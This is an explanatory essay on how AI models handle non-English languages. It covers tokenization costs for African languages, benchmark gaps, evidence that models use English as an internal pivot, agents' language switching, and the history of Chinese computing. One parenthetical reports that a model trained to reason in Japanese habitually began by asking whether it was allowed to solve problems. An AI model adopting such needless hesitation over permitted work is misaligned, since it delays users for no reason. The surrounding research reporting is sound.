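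Khanna and Li repeatedly say that these 2,000 languages have "millions of speakers", but this cannot be true of each one. By Ethnologue's counts, only about 400 languages have a million or more native speakers, including English, Mandarin and the other Strongholds. The definition doesn't require a million speakers either. Khanna and Li say they split the scales at the median for all languages, and the median language has fewer than 10,000 speakers, so a language with 30,000 speakers and healthy transmission could be a "giant". In one place they write, correctly, that the 2,000 languages are "collectively spoken by millions of individuals".

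The percentages have problems too. They add up to 102, and they put 60 per cent of languages in the two high-vitality groups, although at most 50 per cent can be above a median. The 60 per cent figure may be because the graphs seem to draw the line at zero, which is the mean on a standardised scale.

The scheme is also a poor guide to the larger African languages. Only some 340 of the 7,613 languages have an active Wikipedia, so any language with one is almost certainly in the upper half for digital presence. Yoruba, Hausa, Amharic and Wolof all have one, so they are probably Strongholds, in the same group as English. Javanese, Khanna and Li's opening example of a neglected language, probably is too. Page counts show the shortage in these languages much better than the four groups do.

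Khanna and Li's map agrees with other evidence that formerly colonised regions have less web text. Khanna and Li interpret this as a continuation of colonial hierarchies. But the scores cannot separate the effects of colonial rule from those of income, electricity or internet access, which also differ between Europe and Africa.

### Does poor technology reduce writing?

Khanna and Li describe a feedback loop in which users switch to French because a chatbot's Wolof is poor, leaving the next model with less Wolof to learn from. Adelani describes an older version of the same problem, in which writers lacked spell-checkers for their languages and keyboards with the right letters.

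There is good evidence linking the amount of data in a language to how well models handle it. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. Scores rose with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Other advantages may contribute, since the languages with the most web text also tend to get the most attention in post-training.

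It is much less certain that poor tools lead people to write less in their own language. Khanna and Li acknowledge that their figures cover only one point in time. Nobody appears to have followed the same speakers to see whether they write less in their language because a tool handles it badly, or more once a good one becomes available. A company could test this quite easily by releasing a Wolof keyboard or chatbot in some towns a year before others.

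The overall figures so far show little change in English's share of the web. English made up 41.1 per cent of crawled pages in March 2026 and 40.6 per cent in July. W3Techs found it on 49.2 per cent of websites in August 2025 and 49.5 per cent a year later. Burkert and colleagues also find that newer models lose less quality in low-resource languages than older ones did, whereas a simple version of the loop would predict a widening gap. None of this rules out harm to Wolof, which is far too small to affect the totals. Crawls also miss private messages, so people might be writing more Wolof than ever on WhatsApp without adding any of it to the training data.

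Machine-written text could strengthen the loop. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that the share of pages with text written or edited by AI grew faster in English than in other languages. The difference was 3.0 percentage points a year at first and 6.0 in the period ending in August 2026. The number of English pages may therefore grow even if the number of people writing in English does not, though it is unclear whether such pages are useful for training. The study groups all the other languages together, and the checks on its detection software covered no language of sub-Saharan Africa, so it cannot show what is happening to Hausa or Yoruba.

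### How byte-pair encoding favours common words

After filtering, the tokenizer divides the text into tokens. Most tokenizers get their list of tokens from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. It joins that pair into a new token, counts again, and continues until the list is full.

Suppose the sample contains "rain" six times, "in" five times, "train" four times, "gain" three times, and the Hausa word *ruwa* ("water") twice. The list has room for four new tokens.

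| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 18 | in |
| 2 | a + in | 13 | ain |
| 3 | r + ain | 10 | rain |
| 4 | t + rain | 4 | train |

"Rain" and "train" now take one token each, and "gain" takes two (*g* and *ain*). The Hausa word *ruwa* has as many letters as "rain" but still takes four tokens. It is not inherently harder to compress. If the sample had contained *ruwa* 20 times, the first three merges would have built it, and "rain" would have taken three tokens.

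Tokenizer vocabularies have room for 100,000 to 260,000 tokens, enough to include many languages, but the most frequent sequences still come first. The writing system also matters because many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain Latin letter takes one byte, while a letter of N'Ko, an alphabet devised in 1949 for the Manding languages of West Africa, takes two. A character of the Ethiopic script used for Amharic takes three, so it can take three tokens if the tokenizer hasn't merged any of those bytes.

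Users notice the difference because most companies charge by the token. A model also takes longer to write an answer with more tokens, and it can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, so a long conversation or document reaches the limit sooner.

### The tokenization premium in 20 African languages

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured these effects for 20 African languages and 11 tokenizers, mainly using about 1,000 sentences professionally translated into 19 of the languages. Somide calculated each language's tokenization premium by dividing its tokens per word by the tokens per word in English. A premium of 2 means that a word in that language takes, on average, twice as many tokens as an English word.

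All 19 languages had a premium above 1 with every tokenizer. With the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, half had a premium of 1.88 or less. The table compares that tokenizer with those of Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemma 4.

| Language | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| Manding in N'Ko letters | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

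The twentieth language, Nigerian Pidgin, was missing from the main set of sentences. In a collection of news, its premium was only 1.03, because it takes most of its words from English.

A language's script affects its token premium far more than whether the language is African. Hausa has the same premium as Afrikaans, a close relative of Dutch. Bambara, a Manding language, has a premium of 1.98 in Latin letters, less than a quarter of the N'Ko figure. Some European languages also have high premiums. Somide cites a 2026 study by Ovcharov in which Greek and Maltese needed about 3.1 tokens per word and English needed 1.2, a premium of roughly 2.5, which is higher than Zulu's with GPT-5.

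Developers can reduce the premium considerably. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged its list of tokens from 128,000 to about 200,000 and trained on ten times as many tokens in languages other than English. The average premium for the two languages in Ethiopic script fell from 9.26 to 3.24. In Gemma 4, which has a list of 262,000 tokens, it is 2.65.

A longer list of tokens does not help if it lacks the sequences a language uses. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has only 152,000 tokens but a premium of 5.96 for N'Ko. All the other tokenizers, including Gemma 4's with its longer list, have premiums between 8.62 and 8.92. Qwen 3's list presumably contains some N'Ko sequences that the others lack.

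Somide estimates what the premiums would cost a company that answers a million queries a month, each 1,000 words long, with replies of the same length. With GPT-5, the company would pay about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The same Amharic service on Gemma 4 would cost $49,500, less than the English one on GPT-5. Most of that saving comes from Gemma 4's lower price per token, and its answers may not be as good. Providers charge in dollars, so exchange rates also affect the bill. At Somide's rates, the fall of the naira between January 2024 and June 2026 raised a Nigerian customer's bill by 51 per cent in any language, which is more than the premium on Hausa.

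### Tokens per word and tokens per meaning

These costs are overestimated for some languages because Somide's premium compares languages word for word, and some languages need fewer words to express the same meaning. The calculation assumes that a 1,000-word English message also takes 1,000 words in Amharic or Zulu.

"I will see you tomorrow" is *Ngizokubona kusasa* in Zulu, where the first word combines "I", "will", "you" and "see". A hypothetical tokenizer that gave each English word one token and split the Zulu words into *ngi-zo-ku-bona* and *kus-asa* would use five tokens for the English and six for the Zulu.

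| | English | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 5 | 2 |
| Tokens | 5 | 6 |
| Tokens per word | 1 | 3 |

By Somide's definition the premium is 3, so the cost calculation would count fifteen Zulu tokens, but the message takes only six. The Zulu speaker pays for 1.2 times as many tokens as the English speaker to say the same thing.

The general correction is simple:

ratio for equal meaning = premium per word × (words in the other language ÷ words in English)

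Somide reports a premium of 2.26 for Zulu with GPT-5. If Zulu translations had two-thirds as many words as the English originals, the ratio for equal meaning would be about 1.5. Amharic also attaches pronouns and prepositions to other words, so its figure of 7.36 is probably too high. For a language that uses more words than English, the figure would be too low. Somide admits that the method inflates the figures for languages such as Zulu, and also reports characters and bytes per token, which rank the scripts in the same order. The large disadvantage of Ethiopic and N'Ko is therefore real, even if the exact multiples are doubtful.

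Somide could have avoided the problem by directly comparing total tokens, since the sentences were translations of one another. Petrov and colleagues made that kind of comparison in 2023 and found, as Somide reports, that the same meaning could take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. This is an extreme case among the tokenizers of the time, and the gap is much smaller for most languages.

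### How accurate models are in African languages

Somide found practically no relationship between how much GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a language and how well the model performs in it. The comparison used published scores in 15 African languages on tests of knowledge, reasoning about sentences and school mathematics, and the correlation was 0.04. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer.

Wolof and Swahili have almost identical tokenization premiums, at 1.52 and 1.54, but GPT-4o averaged 37 per cent in Wolof and 74 per cent in Swahili. In Amharic, which has a premium of 7.36, it averaged 59 per cent. Somide argues that accuracy depends mostly on how much text in the language the model learned from. This is plausible, and fits the close relationship that Burkert and colleagues found between translation quality and web text. But Somide did not measure the training text, and fifteen languages are too few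 to rule out a moderate effect of tokenization. The published scores also leave out N'Ko, where such an effect might be strongest. A fair test would be to train two models on the same text with different tokenizers.

Azime and colleagues give more recent results for AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in 14 African languages. Among the models they compared, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the highest average score across the African languages. The table shows its scores on six of the tasks and overall.

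| Task | English | Average of African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| Sorting texts by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| General knowledge | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 |
| School mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 |
| All seven tasks, including translation | 81.0 | 67.0 |

The gap is small when a model only has to recognise a few important words, but large when it has to follow every step. A bank in Lagos could probably use such a model to send Yoruba messages to the right department, but should be much more careful about using it to explain a loan.

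Models have improved quickly in the African languages. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 averaged 43.5 in these languages, and the same-sized version of Gemma 3 averaged 52.6. Their English scores were about the same, so the gap between English and the African average shrank from 37 points to 27.

Azime and colleagues published their report in October 2026, but the models in it date from 2024 and 2025. The leading models have since become much stronger, and the scores for African languages have very likely risen too. The closest evidence for 2026 comes from Burkert and colleagues, who observed a narrowing gap in translation across 30 languages, including Kinyarwanda. Those results are weak evidence of how well models do mathematics in Wolof, and a model with a good average could still fail most of the time in one language.

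The mathematics problems are translations of the same school exercises, so the arithmetic is identical in every language. A model that solves a problem in English and fails it in Wolof can do the arithmetic, but cannot reliably work out from the Wolof question which calculation is needed.

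## English as the inner working language of models

An Estonian news report from 2023 described a chatbot as a machine that "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". A language that a system uses as an intermediate step in handling other languages is called a pivot language. If models use English this way, it could explain why a model that solves an arithmetic problem in English fails the same problem in Wolof. The model would do the arithmetic in English but make mistakes when translating the problem from Wolof.

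"Thinks in English" can refer to a model's internal calculations, which users never see, or to the working that many newer models write out before they answer. It can also refer to how an agent behaves. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a search engine, and it may translate a Hindi task into English before starting it. Evidence for one sense does not establish the others, because a model could write its working in Swahili while its internal calculations still resembled English.

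### Reading a model's hidden layers

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that adjust the numbers. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each list. After the last layer, the model compares the list with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary. A closer match gives a higher score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

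The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step early. ("Logit" is the technical name for the score.) A researcher takes the numbers after layer 50, say, treats them as if they came from layer 80, and sees which token they produce.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. One test covered 353 translations into Chinese from French, German and Russian. A French prompt, for example, gave four words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur*, so that the correct next token was 花 ("flower"). In the largest model, the first 40 layers yielded no sensible word. From layer 41 to layer 70 the English word was the likeliest, although the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese word became likeliest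 only in the last ten layers. English also appeared before Chinese when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

The detour through English was weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization is the reason, because each of their Chinese words had its own token, compared with 13 per cent of the Russian words. If they are right, the detour should be strongest in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into pieces, including most African languages.

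### English words or concepts that lie nearer to English

Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers of Llama 2 work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They do not conclude that the model translates everything into English.

A toy model with three numbers in each list shows how this could happen. The first number stands for flowers, and the second stands for language, with positive numbers for English and negative ones for Chinese. The third holds anything else the model tracks. The stored list for "flower" is (3, 1, 0) and the one for 花 is (2, −1, 0). To get a score, the model multiplies the numbers in matching positions of two lists and adds the results.

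| Stage | The model's list | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 | What the lens shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (2, 0, 5) | 6 | 4 | "flower", 88% |
| Last layer | (2, −3, 0) | 3 | 7 | 花, 98% |

In the middle layer the language number is zero, so the list is no more English than Chinese. The lens still shows "flower" because the English word is more strongly linked to the concept, as it would be if the model had learned about flowers mostly from English text. The lens misses the 5 because both words have a zero in that position. It misses a large part of the information in Llama 2's middle layers for the same reason.

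Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the stronger claim that models choose their main words in English and then translate them. They had four models write sentences in several languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word showed up in the hidden layers. In Mandarin, it did for 71 per cent of the words in Google's Gemma 2 and 41 per cent in Aya 23, a model trained on 23 languages. English equivalents showed up much more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words. When Llama 3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but *du* and *le* did not.

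They also steered the models towards a topic by adding a list of numbers to a hidden layer. For example, subtracting a model's list for "hate" from its list for "love" gives a list that pushes a sentence towards love. Lists from English sentences generally worked better than lists from sentences in the language the model was writing in.

This is better evidence than the lens alone, because the intervention changed what the models wrote. But it does not rule out concepts shared across languages. If a model has read far more English, English sentences may yield a cleaner version of each concept. Schut and colleagues also found that the numbers for one topic were quite similar across languages, and that models store the same fact in similar layers whatever the language.

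In Anthropic's 2025 study of circuits, groups of connected parts that do one job inside a model, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same parts became active each time, and other parts then supplied the language of the answer. The shared parts had more direct connections to English words than to words in other languages. Two later papers interpret the study differently, and it partly supports both. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites it as evidence of concepts that belong to no language, while *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that English is the default.

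The amount of English found also depends on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same hidden layers. The plain logit lens showed the most English. A "tuned" lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer, mostly showed the user's language. But it is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may hide an English stage that exists. The third method compares the numbers in the layers, rather than words, with those the model typically produces for text in each language. It also showed less English than the plain lens, especially just after the middle of the model.

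The milder description seems right to me for now, which is that the middle layers lean towards English words in models trained mostly on English, but do not contain English sentences.

### Whether the pivot follows the training text

If this lean comes from the training text, training on a different mix of languages should change it. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of the same size.

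| Model | English in training | Japanese in training | Hidden layers when the answer is in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | English |
| Swallow, which is Llama 2 with extra training | 10% of the extra text | 90% of the extra text | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | Mostly Japanese |

LLM-jp passed mainly through Japanese when producing Chinese and mainly through English when producing French. English therefore has no special status, and a model apparently uses whichever of its well-learned languages is closest to the one it is producing.

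Zhong and colleagues also asked the models, in Japanese, which month the Japanese school year starts in. Llama 2 eventually gave the correct answer, April, but its middle layers favoured September, when American schools typically start. September appeared in one layer of Swallow and in none of LLM-jp's. This is one question from a small set, but it suggests that a pivot language can bring in another country's habits as well as its words.

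The evidence on Chinese is thinner. Tamo and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen 3 leaned towards English in its early and middle layers, but they tested it only in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, not in Chinese. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) found many Chinese tokens in the layers of a smaller Qwen 3, but Chinese and Japanese share so many characters that nobody can count these tokens reliably. Neither result is conclusive, because Alibaba has not published how much of Qwen's training text is Chinese.

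A model without an English pivot is not necessarily better. Tamo and colleagues found no lean towards English in BLOOM, an older model from an international research project, but it solved less than 1% of their school mathematics problems.

### Which language models reason in on paper

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, sometimes at great length. Most of the examples used to train them to do this are in English.

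Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave models mathematics problems in eight languages and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 never reasoned in Arabic at any of four difficulty levels, and it behaved similarly in Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu. Even on the hardest problems, at least 90 per cent of its answers were in the right language, so an Arabic speaker who read only the answer would not notice that the reasoning was in another language.

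Another model kept to the user's language until the problems got harder. It was a small version of Qwen that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger model R1.

| Language | Working in that language, school level | Working in that language, next level | Correct answers, school level | Correct answers, next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
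| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

The model solved more problems at the harder level, most likely because it had stopped working in Swahili. But the two levels contain different problems, so the exact size of the gain means little. A fairer test would give the model the same problems twice and change only the language it works in.

Jinnai tried to train a model to reason only in Japanese. Rewarding the small Qwen 3 for reasoning in Japanese had almost no effect. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 samples of its reasoning contained any Japanese, all in tasks that explicitly asked for it. A version that had already received extensive extra training on Japanese text switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps. So a model may have to know a language quite well before anyone can train it to reason in that language.

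The finished model was competitive on most English tests but did worse than English-reasoning models on Japanese versions of science and mathematics tests. It also scored 86.7 per cent on a test of everyday Japanese morality, while the model it came from, which reasons mostly in English, scored 88.3. On a test of cultural bias the gap was larger, at 85.8 against 97.9. Jinnai blames the training, which consisted mainly of mathematics and code. The results do not show that reasoning in Japanese harms judgement about Japan, but they do show that it does not improve that judgement automatically. (The model also picked up the habit of starting most of its working by asking whether it was allowed to solve the problem.)

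Written reasoning matters most to users of smaller languages. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models reason in the language of each problem, cut the reasoning off at different points and required an immediate answer. On school mathematics, the largest model's average score across all cut-off points was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. In English, it could often give the right answer before that answer appeared in its reasoning, while in Swahili, which it handles badly, it depended much more on finishing the reasoning.

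The language of the final answer is much easier to fix. Tamo and colleagues retrained only the last layers of Qwen 3, which hold 3 to 5 per cent of its parameters. Before retraining, fewer than a fifth of its responses in some tests were in the right language. Afterwards, more than 98 per cent were, across six languages, with no loss of accuracy.

### What agents do when the language changes

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) tested whether agents take the same steps in different languages. The study ran 8 models on equivalent tasks in 41 languages, 2.38 million runs in all, and recorded each run as a sequence of actions, each one of five types: Search, Calc, Translate, Summarize or Finish.

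Suppose an agent's steps are Search and Finish in English, and Translate, Search and Finish in Hindi. Two steps match, so the similarity is twice two divided by the five steps in both sequences, or 0.8. Agents vary from run to run even in one language, so Mukherjee and colleagues ran each task twice and divided the similarity between languages by the similarity between two runs in the same language.

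By this measure, four larger models kept 71 to 73 per cent of their own action pattern when the language changed. This was with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next token. When tokens were chosen more randomly, the figure was 79 to 92 per cent, mainly because the models then repeated themselves less within each language.

These percentages make the agents look more consistent than they were. Because the agents had so few actions to choose from, even runs on unrelated tasks had an average similarity of about 0.56. Under greedy decoding, the average was 0.606 between languages and 0.837 within one language. Subtracting 0.56 from both leaves 0.046 and 0.277, so only about 17 per cent of the agreement beyond chance remained when the language changed. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated a range of 15 to 18 per cent.

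Much of the difference came from translation into English. Translate made up half of all the actions of Qwen 3 and 18 per cent of those of Sarvam-M, a model from an Indian company that specialises in Indian languages. The agents also wrote a short thought before each action. About 99 per cent of the characters in these thoughts were ASCII, the basic set of Latin letters, digits and punctuation, even when the task was in Hindi, Tamil or Odia script. (Hindi in Latin letters would count too, but English is much the likelier explanation.)

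Adding a rule to reason in the language of the task had almost no effect. When tasks were in non-Latin scripts, Gemma 3 wrote its thoughts in a non-Latin script in 0.79 per cent of runs, and Sarvam-M did so in 0.08 per cent. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the rule only on these two models, and they used only one set of tasks for Sarvam-M.

The experiment's design encouraged English. The instructions around the task were all in English, and they required agents to use tools rather than answer directly. The only translation tool was described as "Translate text to English". An agent given a Hindi passage and a question about it had to call a tool, and other tools, such as a calculator, would have been little help. The tools also did not work, since the software recorded each call but never returned a translation.

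Mukherjee and colleagues partly checked for this by removing Translate, after which the agents used Summarize or Search more. Adjusted for the number of steps, agreement between languages fell on four of the six sets of tasks in three models, but on only one in Sarvam-M, which had translated least to begin with. Translating into English therefore probably made the agents behave more alike across languages. But the instructions were always in English, and nobody tried the same tasks with Hindi instructions.

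The 99 per cent figure is therefore best read as a result about agents with English instructions. Reasoning in English is more general, since Shafique and Marchisio found it in models that had no translation tool. Neither study provides much evidence about Africa, because each included only one language from south of the Sahara, Swahili.

### When a pivot helps and what it costs

English can help models a great deal. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) gave two small models multiple-choice questions in the original language, in English or in both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Urdu and Yoruba combined.

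| Test | Model | Original language | English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Qwen 3 | 46.0 | 85.4 | 81.7 |
| Reading comprehension | Llama 3.1 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| General knowledge | Qwen 3 | 28.6 | 35.9 | 44.6 |
| General knowledge | Llama 3.1 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 33.7 |

Qwen 3 could evidently answer most of the reading questions once it understood them. The test has the same questions in every language, so a model that sees only English should score about the same whichever language the English replaced. Qwen 3 did, but Llama scored 82 per cent when English replaced languages such as French and Spanish, and 44 per cent when it replaced Urdu and Yoruba. Something other than comprehension must have affected Llama's scores, so they are poor evidence that English does not help.

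The English passages were probably the originals, free of translation errors. Someone who writes to a chatbot in Yoruba depends on the model's translation and would gain less. Yoruba has one word for an older sibling, *ẹ̀gbọ́n*, and another for a younger one, *àbúrò*. Translating *ẹ̀gbọ́n* as "brother" drops the relative age and may add a sex the writer never specified. Those errors could change the answer to a question about which child should speak first at a family meeting.

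When a model reasons in English, a user who does not read English cannot spot mistakes in that reasoning, even if the model shows it. Translation also adds a step that the user pays for, though reasoning in English may still be cheaper than reasoning in a language such as Amharic, which takes many more tokens.

For most people who want a mathematics problem solved, getting a better answer surely matters more than being able to read the reasoning. The choice is harder for a nurse who has to check the reasoning behind a dose.

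Companies can easily miss errors that arise in translation, because tests in English don't involve translation. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, Qwen 3 correctly answered 99 per cent of a set of simple cause-and-effect questions in its best language and 33 per cent in its worst.

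## Chinese as a second default

Chinese now stands beside English as a default language of technology in China, where phones, websites and chatbots come in standard Mandarin first. This is much less true in Africa, where developers use Chinese models to work in English, Swahili or Luganda. Even Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly reasoned in English when researchers tested it.

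Chinese is also an unlikely default, because engineers spent much of the twentieth century trying to fit it into machines designed for alphabets.

### Keyboards with no room for Chinese

Remington and other American firms sold much the same typewriter all over the world. For Russian they changed the letters on the keys, and for Hebrew they also reversed the carriage. Neither change worked for Chinese, which has thousands of characters. In *The Chinese Typewriter* (2017), the historian Thomas Mullaney describes Western cartoons of imaginary Chinese machines with gigantic keyboards. Some Chinese reformers concluded that China should give up characters.

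The Chinese typewriters that did sell had a tray of about 2,500 loose metal characters instead of keys. The typist moved a selector over the tray and pressed a lever, which picked up a character and struck it against the paper. In the 1950s, typists began rearranging their trays to put characters that often follow one another side by side. Mullaney considers this an ancestor of predictive text.

In 1947 the writer Lin Yutang presented a prototype Chinese typewriter with 72 keys. The typist pressed one key for the top of a character and another for the bottom, and up to eight matching characters appeared in a small window. The typist then pressed a number key to print the right one. Pressing A on an English typewriter prints an A, but on Lin's machine the first two keys only described the character. The prototype never went into production, but Chinese computing still works on the same principle,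 which engineers call input.

Mullaney's *The Chinese Computer* (2024) describes a different obstacle, memory. A legible Latin letter fits into a grid of 5 by 7 dots, while a Chinese character needs about 16 by 16, or 32 bytes. The character set that China adopted in 1980 had 6,763 characters, so a single font took up about 216,000 bytes. A typical home computer of the time had about 64,000 bytes of memory in total.

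Engineers worked around this with extra memory cards, altered printers and hundreds of competing input methods. People can now type Chinese very quickly. Mullaney reports that the winner of a 2013 Chinese typing contest kept up about 222 characters a minute for 20 minutes. Early machines also left out the Amharic and N'Ko scripts, but neither had a market of a billion people or a state that paid for decades of research.

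Most people in mainland China now type in pinyin, the official spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and choose from the characters that the software suggests. Pinyin follows Mandarin pronunciation, so people who speak other forms of Chinese have to spell words as Mandarin speakers say them. A Cantonese speaker who calls Hong Kong *Hoeng gong* has to type *xianggang*. Other methods exist, including some based on the shapes of characters or on Cantonese sounds, but they take effort to find and learn.

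### One code for several countries' characters

Computers store each character as a number. ASCII, the American standard of the 1960s, had 128 codes, enough for English and little else. China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each drew up their own larger standard, so a file written in Taipei could appear as garbled text in Beijing.

Engineers at Xerox and Apple began work on Unicode in the late 1980s to give every character in every script its own number. They planned for 65,536 numbers. The East Asian standards together had more than 100,000 entries, though many were the same character listed by several countries. In a process called Han unification, a committee with members from China, Japan and Korea merged these duplicates and ended up with 20,902 characters.

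Some of the merged characters look slightly different from place to place. In 骨 ("bone"), a small corner near the top sits on the left in mainland Chinese print and on the right in Japanese print, but both forms share one code. The form the reader sees depends on the font, so a Japanese name can appear in a Chinese form if the software misidentifies the language. The simplified and traditional forms of "country", 国 and 國, kept separate codes because existing standards distinguished them.

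Critics, many of them Japanese, objected that American companies had squeezed Asian writing into too small a space. They could point out that Latin A, Greek alpha and Cyrillic A look identical and still have three codes. But Chinese experts were among those who wanted a merged set, so the West was not alone in responsible for it. Unicode later dropped its limit of 65,536 codes and now has about 100,000 Chinese characters. It does not split the merged codes, because that would corrupt existing files, so a shortage of space that lasted only a few years still affects what Japanese readers see.

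### How the state made Mandarin the standard

Spoken Chinese varies as much as the Romance languages do. "He isn't here" is 他不在这里 in Mandarin and 佢唔喺度 in Cantonese, and the two sentences share no characters. People in Hong Kong write Cantonese in messages to friends, but schools and newspapers mostly use a written standard based on Mandarin.

In 1956 the government defined the national language, Putonghua, by the pronunciation of Beijing and the dialects of the north. The constitution of 1982 commits the state to promoting it, but gives every ethnic group the freedom to use and develop its own language. Wang, Jo and Mimno (2025) write in *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* that the government paid scholars to collect and classify minority languages after the revolution of 1949, but that from the 1980s its policy increasingly favoured Mandarin alone. A law of 2000 promoted standard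 Mandarin in public life. The latest law, on "ethnic unity and progress", passed in March 2026. It promotes Mandarin in education and government, and requires Mandarin to be more prominent than the minority language on public signs and texts that use both.

The Chinese government argues that a shared language gives minorities access to jobs and holds the country together. Nigerian leaders defended English in similar terms. But people in China are less free to object. Kikuyu communities in colonial Kenya could at least obtain licences for independent schools. The Tibetan shopkeeper Tashi Wangchuk spoke in a *New York Times* video in 2015 about the lack of schooling in Tibetan, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to five years in prison for inciting separatism.

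China also has more than 1.1 billion internet users, most of whom rarely leave Chinese-language services. Much of what they write is in apps such as WeChat, which outside crawlers cannot reach. This may help explain why only about 5 per cent of Common Crawl's pages are in Chinese.

### What Chinese developers say about their training text

Chinese developers reveal little about the languages in their models. Wang and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of five model families, sometimes using an earlier version when the latest report lacked this information. The table shows four of these families.

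| Model | Training tokens | What its developer says about languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 18 trillion | A "significant portion" is English and Chinese |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | Coverage goes "beyond English and Chinese" |
| InternLM 3 | 4 trillion | English and Chinese web pages made up 86% of an earlier version's text |
| Yi 1.5 | 3.1 trillion | English and Chinese |

None of the four separates English from Chinese, so nobody outside the companies can say which has the larger share. When Alibaba released Qwen 3 in 2025, it listed 119 languages and dialects but again gave no shares. The list included Cantonese, Welsh and Swahili, but not Tibetan, Uyghur or Mongolian.

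### Chinese models and China's minority languages

A Chinese company should find it easier than an American one to collect Tibetan or Uyghur text. Wang and colleagues tested whether this advantage shows up in the models by comparing six from Chinese developers with four from Western ones, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

One of their measures, information parity, divides a model's improbability score for an English sentence by its score for the translation. If a sentence scores 60 in English, 75 in Mandarin and 150 in Tibetan, its parity is 0.8 in Mandarin and 0.4 in Tibetan. A higher parity means that the model handles the translation better relative to the English.

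The Chinese models did better in Mandarin, as one would expect. In Tibetan, Uyghur and Jingpho, a language of the south-west, they did as badly as the Western models. Most models of either kind were close to guessing when they answered reading questions in Tibetan. Across languages, the average scores of the two groups had a correlation of 0.93 for information parity and 0.99 for reading comprehension. (This mainly shows that both groups found the same languages easy and the same ones hard. It would be high even if one group were somewhat better at everything.)

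Wang and colleagues also asked the models to name the language of 101 texts from a corpus of minority languages. Most models recognised at least three-quarters of the Tibetan and Mongolian texts, but most failed on Uyghur and all did badly on Kazakh. Llama 3, from the American company Meta, did best on Uyghur. The scripts probably explain part of this pattern. Tibetan and traditional Mongolian letters are easy to recognise, while Uyghurs and Kazakhs in China use forms of the Arabic alphabet. Kazakhstan mostly writes Kazakh in Cyrillic, so even a model that has learned some Kazakh from the web may not recognise it as written in China.

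Cantonese is in a better position than the minority languages. The Chinese models had higher information parity in Cantonese than the Western models did, perhaps because formal written Cantonese shares so much with Mandarin. The study included no varieties of Chinese besides Mandarin and Cantonese, because most, such as Shanghainese, have no standard written form.

The most likely reason for the neglect is that these languages do not affect a model's reputation. DeepSeek reported R1's results on ten English tests and three Chinese ones, and Alibaba tested Qwen 2.5 in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Turkish but in none of China's minority languages. Wang and colleagues did not interview developers, so this explanation is an inference. A lack of expertise in China seems a less likely reason, because *CINO* (2022) describes an earlier language model for minority languages, including most of the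 six that a UNESCO atlas rated as safe, which have about 25 million speakers. The large general models did not benefit much from such work. All the models in the comparison are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

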